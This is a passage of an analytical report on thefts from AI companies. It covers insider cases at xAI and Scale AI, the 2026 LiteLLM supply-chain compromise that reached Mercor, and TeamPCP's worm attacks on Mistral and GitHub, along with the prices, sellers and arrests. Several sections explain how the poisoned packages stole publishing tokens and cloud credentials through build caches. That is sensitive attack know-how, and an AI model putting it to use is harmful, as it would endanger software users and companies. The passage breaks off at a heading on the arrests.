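xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July Li copied confidential files from a work laptop to personal storage, after deleting browser history and system logs and renaming and compressing the files. That was the day Li received the last of some $7 million from selling xAI shares. Li resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI, and on 1 August signed a certificate of having returned everything. xAI found the copying on 11 August in a routine review of security logs, 17 days after it happened. That is far quicker than Google's 19 months, though Li had already left by then.

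According to xAI, Li admitted taking the files in two meetings with lawyers present and in a handwritten statement. Li then agreed to let an expert search personal accounts and devices. But xAI alleges that Li had changed the password to the most important account on the day of its first letter, and a week later could not remember it. xAI, the plaintiff, estimated that the files could save a competitor "billions in R&D dollars". It did not claim that Li had sold the files, or describe any of them reaching OpenAI.

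xAI tried to make that connection in a separate suit against OpenAI, and failed. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it for good in June 2026. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything, or that its engineers knew Li might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The ruling was about OpenAI's conduct. It did not decide whether Li took the files.

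Scale AI's complaint, filed on 3 September 2025, concerned the business of selling training data. Scale accused Eugene Ling, its former head of engagement management, of downloading more than 100 documents to a personal Google Drive while in contact with its rival Mercor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025). The documents allegedly included strategies for a large customer. Scale also alleged that Ling pitched Mercor to that customer while Scale still employed him, according to Particle's *Scale AI Sues Ex-Employee and Rival Mercor Over Alleged Theft*. Ling apologised but denied any nefarious intent.

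According to TechCrunch's *Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor*, Mercor said that Ling had told it about old documents in a personal drive, that it had never opened them, and that it had offered to have Ling destroy them. Scale sued the month after Ling joined Mercor. If Scale is right, the documents could have helped Mercor win a contract even if they contained no training examples, because a vendor's plan for a customer describes what the customer wants to buy, and a competing vendor can use that immediately.

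### Why a job can replace a sale

Ding took material out through a personal account or storage that the employer did not control, and Li and Ling allegedly did the same. None of them needed to break in. Each also had a new job or the prospect of one, which gave the knowledge a value that selling it through a forum listing would not.

An employer can avoid much of the difficulty that Arrow described by interviewing the person who worked with the files, rather than judging a stranger's files from a sample. It can ask questions for years, and stop paying the salary if the person turns out to know little. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell the company's software team about Google's internal document library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once one had left the job. This oversimplifies trade-secret law but is partly right. Judge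 Lin held that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). A rival that can lawfully hire an engineer has less reason to pay a criminal for the engineer's notes.

An engineer at Valeo, a French car-parts maker, took company files along when moving to Nvidia in 2021, while the two companies were working on a project for Mercedes-Benz. Valeo's staff later recognised their own source code, word for word, when the engineer shared a window during a video call. The parties settled the trade secrets case in December 2025 without disclosing terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025).

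Giving stolen files away is easier than selling them, because the thief doesn't have to find a buyer or prove good faith. Lapsus$ used publication as a threat, while the people who spread NovelAI's model and LLaMA probably had it as their only goal, since they wanted to use the models without asking or paying.

None of the seven companies is known to have lost a training dataset. Thieves took code, weights, internal discussions and chip documentation, and allegedly customer plans. xAI listed training data among its trade secrets but did not specify it among the files it accused Li of taking. The cases therefore provide little evidence of what a collection of expert-written examples might sell for. A dataset may be easier to sell than most of these things because a buyer can use it without its author.

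### Could there have been secret sales?

Private sales, which researchers could not count in the older markets, would be missing from this record too. The victim may not know that anything was taken. Companies find out at once when stolen data is published, so a list of known cases will overrepresent such thefts.

Private brokers of stolen secrets exist. In February 2026 the US government sanctioned Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian, and two companies for brokering trade secrets stolen from an American firm, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). A year earlier it had sanctioned Zhou Shuai, a Shanghai data broker who sold data from sensitive American infrastructure networks, according to dpa-AFX's *US Imposes Sanctions On Chinese Hackers Who Sold Data From Sensitive Networks* (2025). Zhou was the majority owner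 of a cybersecurity company he had set up in 2010, which the US Department of the Treasury said had employed numerous hackers backed by China. Neither case involved AI companies, but both show that stolen secrets can be traded out of sight.

A sale can leave traces, at least when investigators have reason to look, so the absence of a known sale means more in some of the AI cases than in others. It means most in Ding's case, where the FBI searched his home, his devices and the accounts he had uploaded to, the court saw his private messages, and prosecutors who badly wanted to show a transfer produced no evidence of one. Li's case is weaker evidence, because xAI says it could not open the account that mattered most. The FBI did not investigate the OpenAI case at the time, so there is almost no evidence either way. Whoever took NovelAI's model could have sold a copy before it was published,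 though they had only a few days to do so.

Seven cases would be too few even if every one had been fully investigated. Suppose that a third of all thefts from AI companies ended in a secret sale. The chance that seven thefts picked at random would include no sale is

(2/3)⁷ ≈ 0.06,

or about one in 17. That is unlikely but not absurd, and a rate of one in five would leave a run of seven without a sale about a fifth of the time. The real uncertainty is larger, since the seven are not a random sample and thefts that ended in a sale are probably the ones least likely to come to light.

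Researchers and journalists watch the sites where sellers advertise stolen data, so the lack of prominent listings for AI companies' core assets in these years is reasonably good evidence that open offers were rare. Private sales may have happened without becoming public yet. The FBI investigation that led to the charges against Zhou began in 2014, and the US government announced the charges in March 2025. With a similar delay, a private sale of an AI company's dataset in 2024 would not become public until about 2035.

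## March and April 2026: the LiteLLM attack and the sale of Mercor's data

On 30 March 2026 a group calling itself Lapsus$ announced that it had Mercor's files and would sell them. None of the best-known earlier thefts from AI companies had led to such an open offer. Mercor's main product is training data, so the files for sale may have included it. The break-in had begun six days earlier with tampered copies of LiteLLM, a free software library that Mercor used. Engineers and security companies have reconstructed in some detail how the attackers got into LiteLLM, but much less is known about what they did inside Mercor. Most descriptions of the stolen files come from the sellers.

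### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets programmers call more than 100 language models from different companies in the same way, so they can switch models without rewriting an application. A company can also run it as a gateway that passes all the company's AI requests to the various services. TechInformed put its downloads at nearly 95 million a month. LiteLLM needs an access key for every service it calls, and it often runs on machines that also hold keys to the company's cloud storage and databases. A thief who can run code inside it can therefore collect many keys at once.

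The attackers began on 19 March by tampering with Trivy, a free program that checks software for known security flaws. According to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the campaign then spread through npm, the main store of JavaScript packages, and reached a code scanner from the security company Checkmarx. It reached LiteLLM on 24 March and a package from the communications company Telnyx on 27 March.

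LiteLLM, the company that makes the software of the same name, ran Trivy as part of the automated process that tests and publishes new versions. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, explained how they lost control of the package as a result. Their process did not fix Trivy at a version they had checked, so it could fetch a tampered one. All the steps ran in one shared environment, so Trivy could read passwords and keys meant for other steps. These included a long-lived credential for publishing to PyPI, the Python Package Index, where programmers get most Python libraries. Anyone with that credential could release a new version of LiteLLM without changing LiteLLM's own code.

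A long-lived credential works until its owner cancels it, and up to five days passed between the tampering with Trivy and the attack on LiteLLM. PyPI recommends that publishers instead get a new, short-lived credential for each release, and LiteLLM has since adopted this method.

LiteLLM said in its *Security Update* (2026) that the attackers appeared to have bypassed its release process and uploaded two versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub did not contain the malicious code, so a programmer who inspected it there would not have found the attack. The malicious code searched each machine for credentials to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, database passwords, keys for logging in to other computers, and the settings where programmers often store access keys. It then encrypted what it found and sent it to a server LiteLLM did not control.

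Most malicious packages on PyPI are new, often with names that resemble popular libraries, and they depend on somebody making a mistake. The LiteLLM attackers instead put their code into a package that companies already used, and many of those companies' systems installed it automatically. The stolen keys could also include credentials for publishing other packages, which the attackers could target next. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) described this as a cycle that continues for as long as it yields more credentials.

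### How long the poisoned versions were available

LiteLLM says the two versions were live from 10:39 UTC on 24 March for "about 40 minutes". PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, which blocks further downloads. LiteLLM's start time looks right, but PyPI's duration is more credible because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself.

Other evidence supports PyPI's figure. In a timeline from the security company Integrity360, the second version appeared at 10:52, and researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48, when the malicious code accidentally launched so many copies of itself that it crashed their system. If LiteLLM's 40 minutes were right, the quarantine would have begun at about 11:19, before FutureSearch discovered the attack. Integrity360 puts the quarantine at 13:38, which would mean the malicious versions were available for about three hours.

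The number of downloads rules out 40 minutes more firmly. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the poisoned versions and put LiteLLM's normal rate at about 1,700 installs a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000 downloads, even if every user had received a poisoned copy. Over 2 hours and 32 minutes there would have been about 258,000 installs, about 46 percent of them poisoned, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of installs take the newest version.

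The attackers also tried to slow the response. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recorded at 13:03 that somebody had used the owner's account to close the public discussion of the attack on GitHub and hundreds of bots were flooding it with spam. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the library up to 16:00 UTC to check their version, but that cutoff includes a margin beyond the period of exposure. SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* dates the incident to 27 March, probably confusing it with the attack on Telnyx's package.

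The number of victims is much harder to estimate than the number of downloads, because one company's automated systems may download the same library dozens of times a day. Companies whose systems were set to use a specific older version of LiteLLM were safe, as were those using its official container, which fixes the versions of its components. Mercor said it was one of thousands of affected companies, which may be right, but few of the others came forward. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks for the security profession, Mercor was the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being hit by the campaign.

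### Six days inside Mercor

Mercor has said little about the break-in. In a letter dated 25 June, it told people whose data the thieves had copied that the malware had given an intruder access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder had downloaded data (*Notice of Data Breach*, 2026). The company called LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", apparently confusing it with Trivy, and did not identify the systems or the credentials the intruder used to access them.

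Mercor's (2026) public update from the same day lists fixes, including regularly replacing credentials for its cloud platforms, GitHub and online business software, and setting stricter rules for its cloud systems. This suggests that the intruder logged in with stolen keys and then reached the code repositories and storage, where most of the files in the listing would have been. It is weak evidence, though, because companies often take the same steps after any breach.

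The intruder's access began on the day the poisoned versions appeared, so somebody was probably using Mercor's keys within hours of stealing them, although Mercor may be counting the malware's search for keys as the start of the access. Mercor says it detected and blocked the activity quickly, but the access ended only on the day Lapsus$ announced the theft. By then FutureSearch's warning had been public for six days, and LiteLLM was telling affected users to treat every credential on an infected machine as stolen. Either Mercor had not replaced all of its keys or the intruder had found another way in.

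Six days would have been long enough to copy the 4.15 terabytes that Lapsus$ said it had. That requires an average speed of about eight megabytes a second, which a good home broadband connection can reach.

### What Lapsus$ claimed and what Mercor confirmed

BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* itemised the listing. TechCrunch journalists looked at samples that Lapsus$ had posted on its leak site, and Nolan summarised what they saw. The table compares both accounts with Mercor's statements.

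| Material | What Lapsus$ claimed | What journalists saw | What Mercor has said |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source code | 939 GB | Nothing reported | Nothing specific |
| Database of users | 211 GB, with résumés and personal data | Nothing reported | An intruder downloaded some experts' personal information |
| Interview videos and identity documents | 3 TB | Two videos, apparently of Mercor's AI systems talking with contractors | Nothing specific |
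| Data from a private network service, and identity-check files | Included, size not given | Nothing reported | Nothing specific |
| Slack messages and internal tickets | Included in the samples | What appeared to be both | Nothing specific |
| Customers' information | No separate figure | Nothing reported | "Very limited" effect |

There is some reason to doubt these sizes. The Record, a security news site, reported that Lapsus$ claimed on its website to have "hundreds of gigabytes" of Mercor's data, not four terabytes. The reporter may have seen a shorter or earlier version of the claim. The 939 gigabytes listed as source code cannot all be source code. At roughly 40 bytes a line, that would be more than 23 billion lines, several hundred times as many as in the Linux kernel. If the size is right, the repositories must also have held other things, such as recordings, datasets or old copies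 of other people's software. The law firm Hausfeld, which is suing Mercor, describes this part of the stolen data in *Mercor Data Breach* as source code "and internal systems data". Any expert-written examples might well be in this part, but nobody outside Lapsus$ and perhaps Mercor knows.

Mercor says that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. The State of Indiana's breach register (2026) lists 21,677 people affected at Mercor, about 0.4 percent of the experts, including 238 people in Indiana. A class action put the number at more than 40,000, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

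Lapsus$ and Mercor may not disagree much about the videos. If a recorded interview takes up 150 megabytes, a plausible size for 20 minutes of compressed video, the three terabytes Lapsus$ claimed would hold about 20,000 interviews. That would cover only a small fraction of Mercor's experts.

The 211-gigabyte user database works out to about 42 kilobytes for each of five million people, enough to hold everyone's contact details and the text of a résumé. Mercor's assurance covers "sensitive" information, and American laws on notifying victims generally apply to data such as Social Security numbers and identity documents, not employment histories. The company's statement could therefore be accurate even if thieves had copied ordinary details of many more people.

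Mercor has found no evidence of fraud with the stolen data and is offering the people it notified two years of credit monitoring. That would help against loans taken out in a victim's name but would do little about a fake video made from an interview. Ben Colman, chief executive of Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection tools, said Mercor had "handed bad actors the keys" to deepfakes of countless people, according to Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*.

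### Who had the files

Most researchers attribute the attack on LiteLLM to a group called TeamPCP, which specialises in planting malware in widely used software. Lapsus$ offered Mercor's data for sale. The name Lapsus$ goes back to the group that stole from Nvidia in 2022, which relied mainly on tricking people into giving up their logins. Nolan could not establish whether the files had passed from TeamPCP to Lapsus$, or how.

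One explanation is that the groups divided the work. Nolan, citing Infosecurity Magazine, reports that security researchers at Wiz said TeamPCP had recently begun to collaborate with Lapsus$ and with groups that specialise in ransomware and extortion. TeamPCP had also announced that it wanted such partners. This makes commercial sense, because the attack would have yielded more companies' keys than one small group could use, and turning keys into money takes other skills. The old card thieves had sold their surplus for the same reason.

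TeamPCP, or somebody in it, may instead have used the Lapsus$ name because victims would recognise it. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* called the attribution murky but said the evidence pointed to TeamPCP despite the claims made in the Lapsus$ name. Hausfeld's complaint says that TeamPCP claimed responsibility for the intrusion at Mercor, but complaints often rely on press reports, and TeamPCP may have claimed only the attack on LiteLLM.

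If Mercor's dates are right, the intruder was in its systems on the day of the LiteLLM attack. That left little time for Lapsus$ to buy Mercor's keys on the open market, so the intruder was probably TeamPCP or a partner that TeamPCP gave the keys to immediately. Police made no arrests until later in the year.

Who stole the data and who sold it matters to potential buyers. If one group broke in and another ran the sale, each may have kept a copy, and neither could guarantee that the other would delete its copy or stop selling it. Kannegieter raises the possibility that more sophisticated hackers had also been inside Mercor without announcing it, but there is no evidence for this.

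### The price and the missing buyer

BeyondMachines described the listing as an auction, but Kannegieter wrote shortly after the breach that the data was allegedly available for non-exclusive use for $1 million. The two accounts may describe different stages of the sale, or this may have been another sale that was called an auction but had a fixed price.

By selling non-exclusive copies, Lapsus$ could hope for several payments of $1 million, and it avoided a promise of exclusivity that few buyers would have believed. But the first buyer had to be willing to pay that much for data its rivals could also buy.

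The price was less than Mercor paid its experts in a day, but it was still high for files that nobody outside could inspect properly. The samples, which included Slack messages, tickets and two videos, would persuade most people that the group had been inside Mercor, but they gave little indication of whether the four terabytes contained usable training examples. A developer that wanted, say, ten thousand graded legal answers would have been buying all four terabytes in the hope of finding them. The samples also seem badly chosen for such a buyer, who would want to see finished tasks and grading rules. They would have been more useful for frightening Mercor, its contractors and its customers.

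There is no public evidence that anyone paid. Neither Kannegieter nor Nolan reports a buyer, and Mercor did not mention one when it announced the end of its investigation in June. This is weaker evidence of a failed sale than in the Insomniac case, where Rhysida published the files it could not sell. A seller of non-exclusive copies can keep selling them quietly, and a buyer would have good reason to keep silent. Mercor would probably not find out about a sale unless police seized the seller's records or the data turned up somewhere recognisable.

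Mercor could also have bought the data itself. Extortion groups usually approach the victim before or during a sale, and a payment from Mercor might explain a quiet end to this one. Mercor has not said whether it received a demand or paid one.

### What the customers did

Meta acted first. By 6 April it had paused its work with Mercor, according to a WIRED report cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Benzinga reported that the pause was indefinite and that other AI developers were reconsidering their ties with Mercor. A Meta spokesman later confirmed the pause and said the company was investigating, according to *USA* (Bindley, 2026), an extract from a Wall Street Journal article.

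OpenAI kept its projects with Mercor running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary data, which was the main worry because its training projects involved Mercor. It said the breach in no way affected its users' data, and people who chat with its models do not normally send anything to Mercor. GRC Report wrote that Anthropic was also reviewing its exposure. Anthropic declined to comment to the Wall Street Journal, and OpenAI did not respond to the newspaper.

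Mercor wrote in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us over the last few months." But Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reported, citing Meta, that Meta had ended its work with Mercor as a result of its security review. Both claims could be true if Mercor does not count Meta among the frontier labs. If they conflict, Meta's account is probably more reliable, since it concerns Meta's own decision and Mercor has an interest in appearing to have recovered.

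Meta could also leave Mercor more easily than the others because it had taken a large stake in Scale AI, a Mercor competitor, the year before. Google had been moving work away from Scale because of that stake, and OpenAI was phasing out its work there, so both had one fewer large vendor to turn to. Surge AI, Turing, Handshake, micro1 and other companies sell similar data, but moving a project means recruiting and training new experts.

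I don't think OpenAI's decision to stay with Mercor shows that the breach did little damage. Leaving can't undo a leak, so a customer's decision to stay reflects how well it expects Mercor to protect the next project and how much it needs the work. Google's departure from Scale fits this reading. Google had lost no files, but it expected Meta to keep seeing the work Google was paying Scale to do.

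### What a rival could have learned

Some early coverage treated the loss of training methods as fact. The Next Web wrote that the attack had exposed the training methods behind the world's leading language models. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* said the theft had "very likely exposed" sensitive information from Mercor's customers, citing the Slack data and videos in the samples. Nolan was more careful and cited unconfirmed online reports for the possible loss of customers' datasets. WIRED said it was unclear whether the exposed data would help a competitor.

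Kannegieter makes the best case that other AI developers would seek out the stolen data. Mercor's datasets cover specialised work that developers cannot scrape from the web, and companies a little behind the leaders have the most to gain from them. Kannegieter expects such companies, especially in China, to "surely try" to get the data, and points out that American developers have already accused several Chinese ones of mass-distilling their models. This argument is about motive, though, and Kannegieter concedes that it is unclear how much annotated data or how many process secrets the files contained.

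Whether Mercor held a customer's training examples depends largely on where the experts wrote them. Mercor says that many of its customers run projects on their own platforms. Examples written there should stay there, leaving Mercor mainly with the records of recruiting, paying and managing the experts. Mercor did not say that all customers work this way, so some customers' examples may well have been in its storage. It gave each customer the findings that concerned that customer but has not published them.

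Even without any training examples, the Slack messages and tickets could be useful. Contractors ask questions when instructions are unclear, and the answers can show how a developer wants its model to handle difficult cases. Staff discuss how many radiologists or lawyers a project needs and when it has to finish. According to Futurism, Mercor does not tell its contractors whose AI they are training, so a rival could not find out just by hiring one. The messages could connect a project to the company paying for it, unless staff used code names there too.

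That information shows a company's priorities but falls short of a training method. A developer that learns a competitor is spending heavily on tax law still has to find its own tax lawyers and decide how to grade their work. I think OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta most likely lost information of this kind, along with an unknown and possibly small number of examples. Nobody has come close to showing that the thieves took the secrets behind leading models. But if a large share of the 939 gigabytes turned out to be tasks and grading rules, this judgement would be wrong, and $1 million would have been a very low price.

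Kannegieter also worries that companies will have less reason to invest in bespoke datasets if thieves sell them to competitors for a fraction of the cost. So far, Mercor's customers do not seem to have been deterred. If the company's June statement is even roughly right, most of them ordered more after the theft.

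## May to September 2026: Mistral and GitHub code for sale, and the arrests

While Lapsus$ was looking for a buyer for Mercor's files, TeamPCP, the group that most researchers blame for the attack on LiteLLM, went on planting malware in free software. In May 2026 it offered two more collections of stolen files for sale in its own name, one from the French developer Mistral and the other from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Both seem to have consisted mainly of code, so they add little to what is known about the value of expert-written examples. More is known about how the sellers work, because a member of the group explained its methods in an interview, a Google analyst had got into its private chat, and police arrested two men in August.

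### How the worm reached Mistral

A worm is malware that copies itself from one victim to the next. Security researchers called TeamPCP's worm Mini Shai-Hulud, after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*. The original Shai-Hulud had infected more than 180 packages on npm in September 2025, and news reports often blamed TeamPCP for that too. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, sees no indication that the group was behind it, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*. Eriksen thinks TeamPCP cloned somebody else's worm, and that the group was dangerous because it was quick to use techniques other people had published.

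GitHub saves time by keeping files from a project's earlier automated builds in a cache. In *The Spice Must Not Flow*, a talk about Google's work against TeamPCP, Larsen (2026) described how the worm put malicious files in the caches of projects with insecure settings, so that the next build ran the attackers' code. The build machine held a token that let it publish the project to npm or PyPI. The worm copied this token from memory and published an infected version, which searched for more credentials on the computers of people who installed it.

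LiteLLM had switched to short-lived tokens of this kind after the March attack. They are still safer than long-lived credentials, since a thief has minutes rather than months to use one. But they are not much help if malicious code is already running on the machine that requests them.

The worm infected TanStack, a set of free components for building websites that is downloaded more than 177 million times a week. From there it reached one developer's device at Mistral, according to Mistral (2026). Late on 11 May, infected versions of the kits that customers install to call Mistral's models appeared on npm, and one followed on PyPI after midnight UTC. Each stayed up for roughly three hours. The npm versions did nothing because they pointed to a file that did not exist. The PyPI version collected credentials from Linux computers as soon as a program loaded it.

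Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May. Its advisory, written for customers who needed to check their own machines, did not mention stolen repositories. By then, TeamPCP was advertising Mistral's code.

### Two listings and their prices

TeamPCP offered about 450 repositories, or five gigabytes, for a negotiable $25,000. It promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to bid, and said it would release everything for free if nobody bought the files within a week, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The group said the files covered training, fine-tuning, benchmarking and running finished models, as well as future projects. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* listed repository names including "mistral-finetune-internal" and "pfizer-rfp-2025". Hackread could not verify the claims but thought the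 names looked consistent with a real engineering environment.

Mistral confirmed that the attackers had got into a system it uses to manage code. It said the affected files were not part of its core repositories, and that the attackers had not reached its hosted services, user data, or research and testing environments.

Mistral's statement and the seller's claims could both be true. Mistral did not deny that somebody had copied repositories, and only Mistral knows which ones it counts as core. Code for fine-tuning a customer's model, for example, might not be core but still be useful to a rival. An "rfp" is usually a request for proposals, so some of the archive may have been sales work. That could help a competitor bidding for the same customers, but it would not help anyone train a model.

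A model with seven billion weights, small by 2026 standards, takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the five-gigabyte archive could not have held one in that format. It could have included valuable training data, since 100,000 expert-written examples at ten kilobytes each would fill only one gigabyte. However, TeamPCP would probably have advertised such data if the group had known about it.

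GitHub's files came up for sale a few days later. On 19 May the company said it was investigating a break-in to its internal repositories, which it later traced to a poisoned code editor extension on an employee's device. The Hacker News reported that TeamPCP wanted at least $50,000 for about 4,000 repositories, again from a single buyer, and threatened to publish them if no one bought them. GitHub said the group's later figure of about 3,800 was "directionally consistent" with its own investigation, a much clearer confirmation than Mistral gave. A researcher who looked at the material said it included internal projects for Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, along with security tools and code for managing the main site.

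Lapsus$ then joined the sale, and the price rose to $95,000. In an interview at about that time, a TeamPCP member said that $95,000 was the highest offer the group had received, but The Hacker News and Hackread reported it as the asking price. The sellers may have received a bid and adopted it as their new price, or presented their own asking price as a bid to encourage others. No independent evidence of the bid has emerged.

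| | Mistral | GitHub |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repositories, according to the seller | About 450 | About 4,000 |
| Asking price | $25,000 | $50,000, later $95,000 |
| Price per repository | About $56 | $12.50, later about $24 |
| What the company confirmed | A break-in to a code management system, with no core repositories affected | Theft of internal repositories, roughly as many as claimed |

Using GitHub's figure of 3,800 repositories instead would raise its prices per repository slightly, to about $13 and $25. TeamPCP asked between two and four and a half times as much for each Mistral repository as for each GitHub one. It may have expected buyers to pay extra for AI code, but the comparison is crude because a repository can be anything from a single script to years of work by a large team. The group may also have picked round numbers that it thought a buyer might pay within a week.

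Both prices are low compared with what the material cost to make. For $25,000, a developer could buy only about a dozen ordinary training tasks at the top of the usual price range. Lapsus$ had reportedly wanted $1 million for a non-exclusive copy of Mercor's files, 40 times what TeamPCP asked for exclusive rights to Mistral's code. Mercor's archive was much larger and may have included data that a developer could use directly. The low prices could also mean that the sellers were in a hurry or had learned that few people want to buy stolen code.

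### Why TeamPCP preferred to sell

The member who mentioned the $95,000 offer called himself "T". In *TeamPCP Interview Transcript*, published by Yalon, T said that TeamPCP had begun by encrypting victims' files and extorting them, but had found that it earned the same without encryption, in much less time and with less disruption to the victim's business. T had also lost interest in encryption after what he called "the Vect debacle". Asked why the group had not demanded a ransom from GitHub, T replied that it was "here for money, and as quickly as possible", and that GitHub could have made an offer like everybody else if it had wanted to keep its code private.

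Speed also matters because the group steals credentials, which companies cancel once they discover a theft. T said the group gave priority to large organisations and to credentials that were about to expire. A ransomware attack takes further work inside each victim's network and then negotiations that can last for weeks, while posting a listing takes an afternoon.

The group also worked with partners, which T said made it easier to sell information quickly. T described Lapsus$ as "very reliable". In May, after somebody published the source code of a version of the worm, TeamPCP offered $1,000 in Monero for the largest supply-chain attack carried out with it, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). The security firm Dataminr concluded that the contest was a way to find talent and buy access, since TeamPCP said it would buy anything useful the contestants obtained.

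T also said that the group's work did not always appear under its own name, and that what it did publish was usually "only the quick hacks". If that is true, the Mistral and GitHub listings may have been the less valuable part of the business, and better material could have gone to partners or private buyers, as researchers had suspected of the older markets. But the claim could also be a sales tactic, since a seller gains from hinting that he has more valuable goods in reserve.

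The whole interview warrants caution because T was speaking for himself and not for the group, the published English text is a machine translation from Hebrew, and he had customers to reassure. His claim that TeamPCP were not extortionists is doubtful, because the group had invited Mistral to buy back its code and threatened to give it away within a week. According to a July FBI advisory cited by Vicens in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking*, some of the group's victims were later extorted. T may have meant that others did the extorting, but handing them keys would still make the group part of the extortion business.

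His account of the group's origins is also incomplete. *TeamPCP (UNC6780)* (2026), a profile by the Israeli security firm KELA, reports that the group began as a broker of stolen data on Telegram, though it also traces partnerships with ransomware groups. The group may therefore have been returning to its earlier business when it moved from ransom to sales. T's estimate that the group's attacks affected "tens of thousands" of companies is far above the police figure.

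In early July, KrebsOnSecurity interviewed a TeamPCP spokesman whom it connects with the name T and with one of the men police later arrested. He claimed that he stopped committing crimes for the group in March, just before the LiteLLM attack, and earned only about $20,000 from the group in total. If he is the same T, he was still speaking as one of the sellers during the GitHub sale in May. Someone who expects to be arrested has an obvious reason to say he left before the biggest attack and made little money.

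I put most weight on what T said about speed, because it fits how the group behaved. It asked for modest sums, set short deadlines and was willing to negotiate. His claim that sales paid as well as ransoms has no such support. Rhysida had asked Insomniac Games for about $2 million, and nobody has shown that TeamPCP received anything for either collection.

### The same code, for sale again

Lapsus$ put GitHub's repositories up for sale again on 13 June, 25 days after the company's disclosure. According to Daily Security Review's *Lapsus$ Lists GitHub Internal Repos for Sale, Copilot Source Included*, it offered 3,800 repositories to the highest private bidder and again threatened to release them publicly if none came forward. Either somebody paid $95,000 in May and the sellers broke their promise to destroy their copy, or that offer was false or fell through. The sellers had also not carried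 out their earlier threat to leak everything for free, which makes the threat less useful next time.

Mistral's code reappeared in September. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, reported on 22 September that Mistral denied a new breach and that the code on sale looked a lot like the material from May. The denial is plausible, since sellers of stolen data often recycle old files.

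The code could have come back on the market in several ways. TeamPCP may have failed to sell it in May and passed it to a partner. A buyer may have resold it, or the group may have sold it and kept a copy. The group may also have released it for free, as it had threatened, and anybody could then have downloaded it and put it up for sale. Only some of these possibilities involve a buyer, so they have different implications for demand. In all of them, any exclusive buyer in May would have lost exclusivity within about four months.

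TeamPCP's advertisement for GitHub's files should have made buyers expect a resale. In it, the group said its "retirement" was probably near, and a seller about to leave the business has little reason to protect a reputation for keeping promises.

The group's structure made such promises even less reliable. Larsen told KrebsOnSecurity that TeamPCP was a "peer community" of individually skilled people rather than a crew with one operator, so no member could make promises for the others.

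A relisting also harms the victim, even if the thieves have taken nothing new. Mistral had to investigate and answer for the same theft again, and customers who saw only the second advertisement might have thought its security had failed twice.

### Google's analyst in the chat

TeamPCP's openness to new partners also helped a Google analyst infiltrate the group. Using a false identity, the analyst spent months building trust with one of the hackers and was then invited to join. Larsen described the operation at LABScon, a security conference, and to WIRED, according to Infobae's *Un analista de Google se infiltró en una gran banda de hackers* (2026), which dates the analyst's presence to March. The group's private chat had about 12 key members, according to 24tv.ua, a Ukrainian news site that also lists Mercor among the group's victims.

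The analyst found the server where the group stored its stolen credentials. Google warned Amazon and Microsoft, which could then cancel the credentials before anyone used them. 24tv.ua reports hundreds of warnings. The analyst also saw that a member had used AI to write an attack that would have let the group get past two-factor authentication in a widely used login program. Google alerted the program's developer, which fixed the flaw.

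In April TeamPCP fell out over money with ShinyHunters, an extortion group that had been helping it turn stolen access into cash. In revenge, ShinyHunters handed over complete logs of TeamPCP's chats. Infobae reports that the logs went to Larsen, and 24tv.ua reports that they went to law enforcement; both may be true. TeamPCP responded by moving its data to another server and removing people from the chat, including ShinyHunters and the Google analyst, whom it still did not suspect.

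Criminal partners can't take a dispute over money to court, so the most effective thing an unhappy partner can do is expose the other side. In the stolen data trade, this is another drawback of dividing the work between groups, because each partner that makes a sale easier is also another witness.

The order of events suggests that Google had lost access to the chat before the May thefts from Mistral and GitHub, which would help explain why its warnings did not stop them. The information it had already gathered was more useful for identifying the members. One very active alias in the chat also appeared in leaked data from criminal forums, where it was linked to a personal email address. According to Infobae, the owner of that email account had backed up all the stolen material to Google Drive. Google passed its findings to the FBI.

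Other investigators separately identified the same person. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) describes how researchers at the Canadian firm Flare traced a GitHub alias to an account in the suspect's real name on a site that rewards people for reporting security flaws. KrebsOnSecurity had worked out the name in June. These investigations probably drew on some of the same leaked databases, so they are not fully independent, but their agreement still strengthens the identification.

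### The arrests and the charges

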